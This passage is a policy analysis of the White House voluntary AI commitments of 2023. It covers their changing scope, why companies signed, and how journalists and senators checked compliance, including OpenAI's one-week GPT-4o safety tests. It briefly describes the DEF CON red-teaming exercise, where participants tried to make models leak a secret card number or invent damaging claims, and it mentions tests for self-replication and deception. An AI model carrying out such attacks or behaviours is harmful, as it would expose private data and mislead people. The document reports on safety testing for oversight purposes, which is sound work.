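| Leader's new flagship at 150 (own best and industry's best 100) | In | In | In | In |
| Smaller developer's model at 120 (own best 70, industry's best 150) | In | Out | In | In |
| Leader's small model at 120 (own best and industry's best 150) | In | Out | In | Out |
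| Leader's very small model at 50 | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| A product built on the leader's flagship by a company that trains no models | Out | Out | Out | Out |

The two models at 120 are equally powerful and presumably about equally dangerous. But if the September threshold rises, only the smaller developer has to test its model.

The September clause probably sets a threshold that moves with each company's best model, although a fixed threshold seemed the better reading of the July clause. The case for a fixed threshold rested largely on the products that the White House named in July, and it dropped those names in September. Without them, a company's "current most advanced model" most naturally means its best model at the time of release. Under this text, a market leader could release a series of cheaper models, each stronger than anything available in 2023, without testing any of them.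 This mattered less in practice because none of the White House's July examples of frontier models came from a September signatory.

In one case the September clause covers less than July's on either reading. It compares a new model with the best that the company has "produced", whereas the July clause compares it with "currently released models". A developer might train a model that scores 110, keep it in-house, and then sell a version that scores 105 while the best model on the market scores 100. The July clause covers the 105 model because it beats every released model. The September clause doesn't cover it, because it falls short of the developer's own best, provided the 110 model already existed when the developer signed or the threshold rises. Developers do hold models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for about seven months.

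Dropping the examples also caused a problem for images. In July, the White House had named DALL-E 2 as the model to surpass "in the case of image generation", which implied comparing image generators with each other. The September clause did not include this comparison. A company that makes both chatbots and image generators, and whose most advanced model is a chatbot, could argue that no image generator it makes is "overall more powerful". The watermarking promise in commitment 5, which covers only sound and images, might then never apply to that company.

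The change of clause makes little difference to a company that trains no large models. Five of the commitments depend on the scope clause and would have none of the company's models to apply to, so only the three most loosely worded ones remain. If the company later trained its first model, with a score of 20, the July clause would exempt that model, and there would be no earlier model to compare it with under the September clause. The sensible reading is that a first model counts, because it is the most advanced the company has made, but the White House did not address the point.

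The September text also did not specify whether adapting someone else's model counts as producing one. This could have mattered to Salesforce, which describes testing open-source models on its own equipment.

Some of the unchanged wording fits these companies poorly. In commitment 8 they still agree to support "frontier AI systems" that help with problems such as cancer detection, though several of them did not build such systems. Wang and colleagues write that the commitment to secure model weights, for example, seems inappropriate for companies that largely do not develop models. They recommend writing commitments for each layer of the supply chain and specifying which companies belong to each layer.

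### Softer duties on testing and sharing

The White House added a sentence to the opening paragraph acknowledging that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles", and that managing risk under each commitment depends on the system's capabilities. But the sentence does not assign specific responsibilities to specific roles. Scale AI could reasonably cite it to explain why the company had done little about weight security, and so could a model developer that considered its models too weak to need much protection. Because the sentence comes before the list, it affects how all eight commitments read, including the six with unchanged wording.

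Under the September version of commitment 1, companies had to give significant attention to the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

There is a good case for letting companies skip tests that are irrelevant to their models. Adobe would learn very little by checking whether an image generator can copy itself, and the time would be better spent testing for bias or deepfakes. Emily Bender's complaint about the self-replication item is also weaker if a company can skip that test for a model that plainly could not copy itself.

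The difficulty is that the company decides what is relevant, and sometimes it can only learn this by running the test, as the Alignment Research Center did when it tested GPT-4 for self-replication.

A model's use case is a weaker guide to its risks than its capabilities are. A company might sell a general language model to banks as a customer service assistant. That use has nothing to do with chemical weapons, but the model may be as capable in chemistry as a public chatbot. Because the qualification refers to capabilities "and" use case, the company could argue that it only has to test for risks relevant to both. A stricter reader would answer that the phrase lists two things to consider. The White House gave no guidance on which of them should prevail.

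The other qualification in commitment 1 concerns privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. The mention of laws adds little, since the July text already described the commitments as consistent with existing laws and regulations. The mention of contracts matters more because companies negotiate their own. A company that promises a customer or supplier to keep test results confidential can then cite that promise as a reason not to share them.

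Companies that sell to other businesses do have a problem here, however. Cohere customises models for its customers and can run them on a customer's own computers. One of its products answers questions using the customer's private data. Cohere might break its contract with the customer by letting outside experts attack such a system, or by warning a rival about an attack that had exposed the data. A narrower exception for customers' confidential information would have solved this without covering every other contract a company signs.

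The White House also put the phrase in odd places. In commitment 1, it qualifies the companies' statement that they understand red-teaming to be essential, but not their promise, two sentences later, to develop a testing regime. In commitment 2, it qualifies the ways an industry forum "can" help companies share information, which were already optional. Read strictly, the phrase excuses companies from almost nothing. But a company in a dispute would surely argue that it applies to the whole commitment, and the White House presumably meant it to have some effect.

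Whether the September text was stricter overall depends on the company. Under the July text, the smaller developer with a model at 70 would not have had to red-team the model or publish a report on it. The September text required both, and also required the developer to protect the model's weights before release and cover the model in a bounty scheme. It was therefore stricter for this developer, even though it allowed some risks to be left out of the tests. For a company at the frontier, the September text would have been looser, because it covered the same flagship models but allowed more reasons for testing them less.

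### Whether the July signatories switched

Switching to the September text would have suited OpenAI better than Meta or Inflection. Meta's and Inflection's models seem to have trailed the frontier, so the new scope clause would probably have covered more of their releases.

There is no sign that any July signatory switched to the September text. The White House attributed the September promises to "these eight" companies and reported no new agreement with the original seven. OpenAI's page on the commitments carries the July text, including its scope clause. In a November overview of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2024) lists the White House's but restates neither scope clause, referring readers to the full documents for details.

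It is safer to conclude that the July and September texts applied side by side than that the new clause replaced the old one for every company. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments" in September, which could suggest a replacement. But they do not report that the July signatories agreed to the change, and a company can hardly be held to a new version of its promise without agreeing to it.

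As a result, the companies that the White House had first singled out as leaders could have a lighter duty than some that joined later. Suppose the best model on the market rated 100 for capability. A September signatory that improved its own best model from 60 to 70 would have to arrange outside testing and publish a report. A July signatory that improved its own from 80 to 90 would not, although its model would be stronger and might well have more users.

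### Who asked for the changes

No published account explains who asked for the new wording. The closest thing to an official reason is in Saenz's CNN story, *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*. A senior administration official told her that the July commitments came from companies training large AI systems, while the new round included a broader part of the industry, such as "business to business" companies and those doing creative work. The official did not mention any change to the text, but the sentence on roles and the phrase about use cases closely fit that description of the companies.

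Cohere's public statements are also consistent with this. Days after signing, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Axios (2023) that business customers needed protection against models leaking their proprietary data. He also wanted guidelines for specific uses such as medicine and law, and thought that extreme scenarios distracted from more likely risks such as misinformation and phishing. A company with those views would have welcomed the exception for contracts and the freedom to skip irrelevant risks. But Gomez did not claim to have asked for either, and officials used to dealing with corporate lawyers could have anticipated that companies would want them.

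The companies had a less obvious reason to ask for the new scope clause, since the July version would have exempted most of what the eight were likely to release. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, told a Senate subcommittee that exceptionally large "frontier" models, more capable than ChatGPT, were a natural concern for regulators. His view was much closer to the July clause than to the September one. Officials had a stronger motive to change the clause, because under the July wording the eight new signatories' promises on testing and reporting would have covered hardly any models. Officials may have accepted softer duties in exchange for wider coverage, though nobody involved has described such a bargain.

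## Why later companies signed

None of the eight September signatories appears to have published an explanation of how it decided to sign. The evidence consists of press statements, the companies' other dealings with Washington, and the order of events. Possible reasons include an invitation from the White House, pressure from Congress, customers who wanted reassurance, a hope of influencing the coming executive order, the need to keep up with rivals, and the small burden of signing. Several could apply at once, and the reasons may have differed between companies.

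### What the companies said

Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, told Axios he was "really excited to see the White House step in". Adobe already led the Content Authenticity Initiative, which develops ways to show when someone has made or edited content with AI, and Rao wanted "momentum from the White House" behind such work. In a case study for Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Media Framework* (2024), Adobe later described signing as one of the ways it had set out its goals on harm and risk.

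Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, liked the timing because the promises had come before wide deployment. "I think this time we are early", he said in Axios' *Cohere CEO* (2023). NVIDIA announced its "support for voluntary commitments" that the Biden administration had developed, although NVIDIA was itself making those commitments.

Akash Jain of Palantir called AI governance "essential for open competition and maintaining US leadership" in a statement that FedScoop carried, and praised talks that could lead to safeguards "without stopping AI development". This matched the company's earlier position, as its chief technology officer had told a Senate committee that any pause in AI development could let China get ahead, according to Gizmodo's *Palantir Among First Tech Firms to Promise White House They Won’t Use*.

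Scale AI published the fullest statement, *Our Commitments to Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The company wrote that making models safer as they improve was "not only the right thing to do, but practical". It added that companies could keep the commitments only with "robust foundation model testing and evaluation". Scale AI had built a platform for this testing, so it stood to gain customers if other signatories took their promises seriously.

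A year later, Salesforce recalled in *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024) that it had signed alongside "seven other enterprise AI companies", meaning companies that sell to businesses. That description fits IBM better than Stability AI.

Axios, FedScoop and Gizmodo did not quote IBM or Stability AI on the day of the announcement, but both companies had addressed senators that May. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023), IBM's privacy chief urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Stability AI's chief executive, Mostaque, argued in *The Importance of Open Models for Transparency, Competition, and Resilience in AI* that openly available models would put AI "in the hands of workers and firms". Neither position explains why the company signed four months later, though IBM's fits the September commitments,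 which allow for a model's use case.

Most companies would have said much the same whatever their reasons for signing, so their statements are more useful for learning about each company's business and what it wanted from the government next.

### An invitation from the White House

Eight companies, some of them competitors, agreed to the same revised text and sent people to the same meeting on the same day. The White House almost certainly organised this. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) says that officials were "convening additional industry leaders". The official who spoke to Saenz described the new group by type, which suggests that somebody had deliberately drawn up a list.

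It is less clear whether the White House or the companies made the first approach. A company might have heard about the July announcement and asked to join. Deccan Herald's *White House says 8 more companies have pledged to make AI safe* described the July round as an "industry-led effort", while Nvidia credited the administration with developing the commitments. The White House did not publish a list of the companies it had asked, so outsiders can't tell how many, if any, declined.

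An invitation explains how a company got the choice to sign. Why it accepted is harder to explain, though declining a request from the president's chief of staff may itself have seemed risky, especially for a company with government contracts.

### Senator Warner's letters

The clearest pressure from Congress came from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. In April 2023, before the commitments existed, he wrote to several AI companies about security. He asked them to assess how a compromise of their systems would affect other systems, to spend more on internal security, and to document their systems' abilities, limitations and training data.

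On 24 July, three days after the first announcement, Warner (2023) wrote to President Biden. He praised the commitments but objected that they applied largely to the companies' most advanced products. Less capable models also carried risks, he argued, and because more people used them they could "produce the most frequent examples of misuse and compromise". Developers had also released a growing number of capable open-source models without comparable promises. He made three requests:

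- The administration should keep working with the industry to extend all the commitments to less capable models.
- Companies should add "lightweight consumer-facing commitments". These would cover licensing terms and monitoring after release, to prevent sexual images made without consent, social scoring, real-time facial recognition without legal safeguards, and help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.
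- The government should give companies a better way to report threats. Leading developers had "confided" that they would not know how best to report a suspected break-in, or foreign operatives using their tools to write malware. Warner's committee had approved a provision on this in June.

On 16 August, Warner (2023) wrote to thirteen companies. He thanked the seven July signatories and asked them to apply the commitments voluntarily to their less capable models. The other six were Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI. He told each of them, "I was hoping to see your company included", and asked whether it was already talking to the administration about joining. He also asked whether the company already did some of what the commitments required and, if not, whether it was willing to make them. His last two questions were whether it would go further and what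 else such a list should contain. The Record's *Senator calls on Google, OpenAI and others to commit to AI safeguards* reported the six letters as an expression of disappointment.

Scale AI and Stability AI signed 27 days later. Apple signed after eleven months. Databricks, Midjourney and Mistral AI are not among the sixteen signatories.

The companies may already have been in talks with the administration when Warner wrote to them. He clearly thought this possible, because he asked them whether they were. If so, they were already likely to sign, and his letters may not have been what persuaded the first two or, eventually, the third. Four weeks is also a short time for a company to open discussions, have its lawyers review a text and agree to it, though a small company could manage.

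Warner's choice of recipients also makes it hard to judge whether his letters had any effect. He wrote to companies he considered leaders in AI, and the White House was recruiting "leading" companies as well, so both could have chosen Scale AI and Stability AI independently. The other six September signatories (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce) signed without receiving one of his August letters. To tell whether a letter raised a company's chances of signing, one would need to know how many similar companies got no letter, and how many of those the White House invited. In its statement, Scale AI thanked the White House and did not mention Warner.

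His influence on the wording is a little more plausible. He asked the White House to cover less capable models, and seven weeks later the September scope clause partly did so, though only for the new signatories. But none of his consumer-facing commitments made it into the text, and officials had their own reason to widen the clause, because the earlier version would have covered few of the eight new companies' models.

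Other pressure from Congress was less specific. Nvidia's chief scientist testified to a Senate subcommittee on the day of signing, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due at Schumer's closed-door forum the next day. A company about to face senators had an obvious reason to arrive with a pledge, but no senator was threatening a particular law that companies could avoid by signing. A Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail called the commitments a stopgap because Congress had passed no significant AI legislation.

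### The DEF CON exercise

Before Warner's August letters, several of the September signatories had worked with the White House on a public test of language models. The test took place from 11 to 13 August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hackers' convention in Las Vegas. The AI Village, a group of hackers and researchers within the convention, ran it with two nonprofits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. The White House science office had backed the plan in May and announced that Scale AI would build the testing platform. Scale AI called the test the largest red-teaming exercise to date.

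About 2,200 people took part, producing more than 17,000 conversations. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop and chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a credit card number it had been told to keep secret, or to make up a damaging claim about a real person. The models appeared under code names, so participants did not know whose product they were attacking. Participants submitted conversations they thought had succeeded, and judges awarded points.

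The exercise was closer to Anthropic's earlier work with crowdworkers than to OpenAI's work with specialists and, like that earlier work, was unlikely to uncover dangerous capabilities. Most of the models it tested were already available, so taking part would not by itself have met the promise to red-team new releases.

Eight organisations supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Scale AI provided the platform, so half of the September signatories had already joined a red-teaming exercise that the White House supported. The overlap is especially noticeable among the six companies Warner had hoped would sign. His letters to four of them mention letters he had sent them in April, while the wording of those to Databricks and Mistral AI implies that he had not written to either before.

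| Company | Warner's April 2023 letter | Role at DEF CON | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | None | July 2024 |
| Databricks | No | None | Never |
| Midjourney | Yes | None | Never |
| Mistral AI | No | None | Never |
| Scale AI | Yes | Built the platform | September 2023 |
| Stability AI | Yes | Supplied a model | September 2023 |

All six companies got the August letter, but the two that signed the following month were the two that had taken part in DEF CON. This suggests that existing contact with the White House is the better explanation. However, six companies are far too few to settle this, and contact was neither necessary nor sufficient for signing. Adobe, IBM, Palantir and Salesforce signed without taking part in the exercise, while Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, took part and never signed. A company already comfortable with public testing might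 also have been more willing both to join DEF CON and to sign, without one causing the other.

### Customers and federal buyers

The companies gave more evidence of wanting to reassure customers than of any other motive. Gomez told Axios that guidelines for uses such as medicine and law would help Cohere's customers "feel comfortable actually pressing the button on deployment". A company with hesitant customers has good reason to want a respected third party's endorsement.

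Salesforce made a similar argument after Biden signed the executive order in October 2023. It described a "trust gap" among its customers, who were keen on AI but worried about privacy and ethics, and said they looked to governments to set standards. Both companies had an interest in presenting regulation as something their customers wanted. Still, this account of commercial motives is more specific than anything in the July signatories' statements.

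However, the commitments contain little of what these customers apparently wanted. They set no rules for medicine or law, and mention privacy mainly as a subject for research. A bank deciding whether to trust Cohere with its records would learn almost nothing useful from reading them. If Cohere's signing reassured the bank, it was because of the association with the White House and the other signatories.

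That kind of reassurance depends on who is allowed to sign. If any company could add its name to an unenforced pledge, careless companies would sign as readily as careful ones, and buyers would have no reason to be reassured. A list controlled by the White House would reassure them more, because being on it would at least show that officials considered the company important. The demand for trust and the White House invitation therefore explain the later signings better together than either does alone.

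Federal agencies were customers as well. On the day of the signing, the White House announced that its budget office would soon publish draft guidance on how agencies should develop, buy and use AI (Ordoñez, 2023, *These tech giants are at the White House today*). Palantir sent the president of its US government business to the meeting, and Scale AI filed its statement under "Government" on its website.

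Cohere went furthest in its October submission to the Senate. On the first page, it called itself the only large language model developer to have signed both the updated White House commitments and a similar Canadian code. On the next page, it asked federal agencies to buy AI from newer companies instead of established ones. It also asked for pilot programmes to encourage public bodies to use newer companies' products, and tax credits for businesses that used them.

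This is good evidence that Cohere thought its signature could help it win business, but weaker evidence of why it signed, because a company can find a use for a credential after getting it. There is no sign that any agency required suppliers to sign or favored those that had.

### A say in the rules

The administration was still drafting its executive order in September, and Biden issued it about seven weeks later. A company that wanted to influence the order might have hoped that signing the commitments would make officials more willing to listen. Salesforce later listed its signing as one example of "proactively engaging with governments" on AI rules.

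Adobe used the occasion to promote its proposed Federal Anti-Impersonation Right (FAIR) Act. Rao published more details of the proposal on the day Adobe signed, according to *Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator* (Meyer, 2023). Copyright protects a particular work but not an artist's style, which people can now copy using AI with little skill or effort. Under Adobe's proposal, creators could seek damages from anyone who used AI to impersonate them or their style for commercial gain. The person who made the imitation would be liable, not the company that sold the tool, and Meyer pointed out that this would broadly benefit Adobe and its peers. Axios reported that Adobe was also urging the other new signatories to support the bill.

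But Adobe's example only weakly supports the idea that companies signed to gain influence. Rao had already put the proposal to a Senate committee in July, two months before Adobe signed, and it required an act of Congress, so the executive order could not enact it. Signing gave Adobe publicity for its existing campaign.

Palantir didn't need to sign to reach policymakers either. *OSTP National Priorities on AI*, Bowman and Jagasia's submission to the White House science office, cited the company's earlier comments to the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and its evidence to a committee of Britain's House of Lords. IBM, Adobe and Nvidia had all testified to the Senate by the end of signing day. Merve Hickok, who led the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy, complained in the Deccan Herald that technology companies "influence policymakers in multiple ways" and that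 officials should not favour them over civil society. If the companies did have that many ways to influence policymakers, signing would have added little.

A more modest version of the explanation is more plausible. By signing, a company helped make the voluntary promises look like normal industry practice, and the administration openly treated them as a step toward its executive order. Companies that preferred the September wording, which allowed for different roles and uses, had some reason to support it by signing. None of them has described this as a motive.

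### Rivals and the price of signing

Many of the eight had competitors or customers who had signed in July. Cohere's Senate submission names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic as its main rivals, all of which signed in July. IBM and Salesforce compete with Microsoft, Google and Amazon for corporate software budgets, and Stability AI's image generator competed with OpenAI's. For Nvidia and Scale AI, the July signatories were mostly customers. Scale AI described itself as "the data partner for the leading model developers" and said it was "grateful to join fellow industry leaders".

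The eight later companies may have signed because rivals had. None of them said so, and few companies would, but it is a reasonable inference from who competes with whom. Cohere, for example, would have found it awkward to explain to customers why OpenAI had made safety promises to the president and it had not. The same pressure should have applied to Midjourney, which did not sign even after OpenAI, Adobe and Stability AI had.

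Signing also required little change from some companies. Those that trained no large models had few obligations under the September text, and others already did part of what they were promising. Since 2022, according to Partnership on AI, every image downloaded from Adobe's stock library had carried a label recording that Adobe had licensed it. Extending the same technology to AI-generated images suited Adobe's business whether it signed or not. In April 2023, Nvidia had released NeMo Guardrails, free software for keeping a chatbot's answers accurate and appropriate.

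For Cohere and Stability AI, by contrast, the wider scope clause probably made signing more burdensome than under the July text. Signing could also bring unwelcome attention. Gizmodo responded to the announcement by reviewing Palantir's work for immigration authorities and Ukraine's military, and reported that the company did not answer questions about its military and government contracts.

Signing required little of a company, which explains why it would not refuse but not why it would accept. This also doesn't explain why only some companies signed, because the commitments would have been about as easy for Databricks or Midjourney to accept as for their competitors.

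### Apple's signature

Apple signed on 26 July 2024, just over a year after the first seven companies, and Reuters reported that it joined 15 other firms. Its case is useful because its products changed a good deal during that year while many of the pressures on it stayed nearly the same. In June 2024, Apple had announced Apple Intelligence, a set of generative AI features for its phones, tablets and computers.

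Warner's letters don't explain Apple's decision well, because he wrote to the company in April and August 2023 and it didn't sign until the following summer. Apple can't have signed to shape the executive order, which Biden had signed nine months earlier. How little the commitments required is also a weak explanation. They would have required least of Apple in 2023, when it had no major generative product for the promises on testing and reporting to cover, but it signed just as those promises began to matter to it.

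Competition with rivals fits Apple's timing only if the pressure to sign depends on having a comparable AI product. Apple did not follow when Google and Microsoft signed in July 2023, but it was not yet selling such a product, so few people would have compared its safety promises with theirs. That comparison became possible after June 2024.

Apple's most likely motive was to reassure the public and the authorities about a new product. GZERO Media's *Apple signs Joe Biden’s pledge* took this view, describing Apple as "playing nice with the Biden administration" while it prepared to release phones that used OpenAI's systems as well as its own. This is an outsider's interpretation, and Apple may have had other reasons. Few phone buyers can have known about the pledge, so Apple seems more likely to have signed with regulators and journalists in mind than customers.

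The White House may also have influenced the timing, since an administration that had promoted the commitments for a year would have welcomed a company of Apple's size around the first anniversary. It is not publicly known whether officials had also asked Apple in 2023 and it had declined. If so, a product launch changed its answer, but otherwise Apple may simply have signed when it was first asked.

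The September signatories also had new products to reassure people about. In August 2023, Adobe promised to cover business customers' legal bills if anyone sued them over copyright in images made with Firefly, and by October Cohere had released its question-answering assistant. But so many AI companies were launching products in 2023 that almost any signing date would have fallen close to a launch.

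### The companies that stayed out

Databricks, Midjourney and Mistral AI do not appear to have explained publicly why they did not sign, and their businesses do not obviously explain it, since similar companies signed. Databricks sells data and AI software to large organisations, so its customers presumably had the same worries as those of IBM and Salesforce. Midjourney makes an image generator, as do Adobe and Stability AI. Mistral AI is French and publishes the weights of many of its models, but Cohere is Canadian, and Stability AI was based in London and also published weights.

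Mistral AI and xAI may not have signed in 2023 partly because they were so new. Mistral was only a few months old at the time of the September signing and had not yet released a model. Elon Musk announced xAI nine days before the July signing, and the company released its first chatbot that November. This does not explain why neither company joined later, when Apple did.

Opposition to voluntary promises doesn't explain why xAI and Mistral AI didn't sign, either. In May 2024, both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments arranged around a summit in Seoul. Musk had also signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which goes well beyond anything in the White House text. Politics may have been a reason in his case, since he was on poor terms with the Biden administration and endorsed Donald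 Trump for president two weeks before Apple signed. But Musk has not given this as xAI's reason, and it would not apply to the other companies that didn't sign.

Another possibility is that the White House never asked Databricks or Midjourney to sign. It never presented the commitments as open to every developer, and it announced new signatories only twice. If so, the missing signatures are not evidence of what either company thought of the commitments.

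## Company accounts and press investigations, 2023 to 2025

There was no official monitor, so journalists, a few independent researchers and the companies themselves checked whether the commitments were kept, until Wang and colleagues scored sixteen signatories in August 2025.

### The first reviews

Kevin Roose of the New York Times published one of the earliest assessments, *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?* (2023), within days of the July announcement. No company had yet had time to keep or break a promise, so he could assess only the wording of the eight commitments. He judged the deal more symbolic than substantive, because nobody could enforce it and many of the promises described precautions the companies already took, but he thought it was a reasonable first step. For red-teaming, he wanted the industry to agree on a standard set of safety tests, such as the Alignment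 Research Center's tests for self-replication. He wanted the federal government to fund such tests, since companies that pay for and oversee their own have a conflict of interest.

A year later, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven July signatories what they had done. Six replied and Inflection did not comment. She showed the replies to two outside experts, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who later co-authored the 2025 scoring study. Her article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), reported more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and reporting to the public.

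All six companies said both staff and outsiders tested their models. Anthropic, for example, said the British government's AI Safety Institute had tested Claude 3.5 before its release. Google had developed a watermark called SynthID, and Amazon was adding an invisible watermark to images from its Titan generator. Hickok welcomed the testing but wanted independent researchers to have wider access to the models. Bommasani wanted evidence that the companies' measures reduced the risks, since their replies mostly listed activities.

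Part of the contrast Heikkilä found may come from how she collected her evidence. When a company says it red-teams its models, a reporter can rarely check how well, but anyone can see when a public report is thin or missing. Promises about internal work will therefore tend to look better kept than promises to publish.

Transformer published a harsher review the same month, based largely on the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the companies' safety efforts. He found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested their models for self-replication, one of the five areas in commitment 1. Meta replied that it did not test for self-replication specifically but did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to it. Stein-Perlman also found that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, and that the bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks (prompts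 that get around a model's safeguards).

Stein-Perlman nonetheless thought that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments. The scope clause may not have required Meta to red-team Llama 3, its best model in early July 2024, because the model trailed the leading ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta does not seem to have used this additional defence. Grant Fergusson of EPIC pointed out that, even for the companies with the best answers, outsiders did not know the results of the red-teaming or exactly what the companies had tested for.

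### What the companies reported

In late 2024, shortly before Donald Trump returned to the White House, FedScoop reported that only a handful of companies would comment on whether they were sticking to Biden's commitments. Those that did were positive. Miller (2024) reported in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players* that companies said they were working to fulfil the promises, while some of their former employees and board members were taking warnings to Congress.

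The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, published the fullest set of company statements. In December 2024, it asked signatories to describe their progress in writing, preferably one commitment at a time. The emails it later published include accounts of the White House commitments from Amazon, Google, Inflection, OpenAI, Palantir and Stability AI. The institute rated companies only on a separate elections pledge. According to *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), it accepted the companies' written claims "as truthful and honest" and did not check them against outside information.

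OpenAI gave the most detail on external red-teaming. It named Apollo Research and METR as outside groups that had assessed its advanced models. METR is the successor to the Alignment Research Center team that had tested GPT-4. OpenAI also said that more than 70 external experts had helped assess GPT-4o, and that the American and British safety institutes had received early access to a research version of its o1 model. Amazon wrote that it had worked with other companies on tests for deception and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not name the companies.

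Google's answer on the same commitment was less direct. Google mentioned ongoing red-teaming of its frontier models, a new internal team for content risks, and a $10 million industry fund for independent safety research. It did not name any outsider who had tested a specific model, although external testing is half of what commitment 1 requires.

The answers on information sharing were weaker still. Google cited its contributions to a federal research programme and an industry safety benchmark, and its signature on a later set of international commitments. None of these involves warning a rival or a government about a dangerous capability. OpenAI came closer, describing a Frontier Model Forum working group that would create a confidential channel for such warnings, but eighteen months after signing it was still describing what the channel "will aim" to do.

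Companies also had considerable freedom to decide what counted toward a commitment. Under its promise to help citizens understand AI, OpenAI listed case studies of its customers, including the jobs website Indeed and the drug company Moderna.

In January 2025, Inflection wrote that it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams" in evaluating its models, that it had no formal watermarking system yet, and that it planned to publish regular reports on its systems. It had promised outside red-teaming, watermarks and public reports in July 2023. These admissions make its account more convincing, because a company has little reason to invent shortcomings.

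Even so, Inflection may not have broken its commitments. In March 2024, it had released Inflection-2.5, which by its own account approached GPT-4's performance without matching it. Quite possibly, then, Inflection never released a model covered by the July scope clause. The company did not use this defence either, and answered as though the commitments covered everything it made.

The statements also went out of date quickly. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Brennan Center that it tracked four broad areas of dangerous capability, including persuasion. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that by mid-April OpenAI had removed persuasion from the areas it would assess before a release. This was not a breach, because the commitments do not mention persuasion.

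### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. On 12 July, the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed some of the safety testing into one week to meet the launch date. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." They also said that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

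The tests came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for detecting catastrophic risks. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it. The Post linked the tests to OpenAI's promise to the White House to red-team its major releases.

OpenAI did not dispute the main facts. A member of its preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had done practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities so that work could start as soon as the model was ready. It had also agreed with senior executives in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. She added that it had carried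 out extensive internal and external tests to comply with the White House commitments, and had held back some features for further safety work.

The commitments probably applied to GPT-4o. Held's answer largely settles the question, because OpenAI itself treated them as applying. OpenAI had also announced the model as equal to GPT-4 Turbo, its previous best, on English text and code, and better at other languages, images and sound. GPT-4 Turbo was an improvement on GPT-4, the model named in the July text.

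It is much harder to show that OpenAI broke commitment 1, which sets no minimum time for testing. The week also covered only part of the work, since the 70 or more outside experts did their red-teaming separately. OpenAI told the Brennan Center that it used weaknesses these experts found in earlier versions of the model to design tests for later ones. That method is sensible, but it leaves unclear how much time the experts spent testing the version released to the public.

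The sources objected to the order of events. OpenAI sent out party invitations before it had the results, which suggests it had decided to launch whatever they were. The fallback plan partly answers this, because a bad result would have changed which version OpenAI launched, though apparently not whether it launched one that day. The commitments would have allowed either. The accounts of three unhappy employees can establish that the work felt rushed, but the Post did not report any test OpenAI skipped or danger it missed, and many of those who complained had expected the model to pass.

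OpenAI's report on GPT-4o received less attention. Commitment 6 required one, and OpenAI published the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. A rule printed with the card allows the company to deploy a model only if its risk rating after safeguards is "medium" or lower, which goes further than anything in the White House text. But the public had been using GPT-4o for almost three months before it could see the model's ratings. OpenAI cited the card in its statement to the Brennan Center as evidence that it was keeping commitment 6. It pointed out that the card for its image generator DALL-E 3 had appeared before release, but gave only the month of publication for GPT-4o's.

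The White House responded mildly to the Post's story. Spokeswoman Robyn Patterson said that leading companies had made voluntary commitments on independent testing and transparency, and that the president "expects they will meet" them.

### Questions from the Senate

Ten days after the Post's report, Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote to Sam Altman (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They asked OpenAI twelve questions and requested answers by 13 August.

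In three questions about outside testing, the senators asked whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release, whether it planned to involve such experts in its testing and governance, and whether it would give government agencies its next foundation model to test before deployment. In their final question, they requested documents showing how OpenAI "plans to meet" its commitments to the White House. That wording allowed the company to answer by describing its intentions. A request for the dates, testers and findings of the GPT-4o tests would have been harder to evade.

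Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the senators on 31 July. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), he wrote that the company was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process". He also said it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years, and would not enforce agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. OpenAI had made the computing promise separately from the White House commitments. The senators had asked about it first, citing a Fortune story that the company had not kept it.

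Staff agreements mattered to outside scrutiny because the Post had learned about the GPT-4o tests from people who feared retaliation, and nothing in the commitments would otherwise have made the story public. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for its revised employment agreements and for the number of requests it had received from employees wanting to disclose information to federal authorities.

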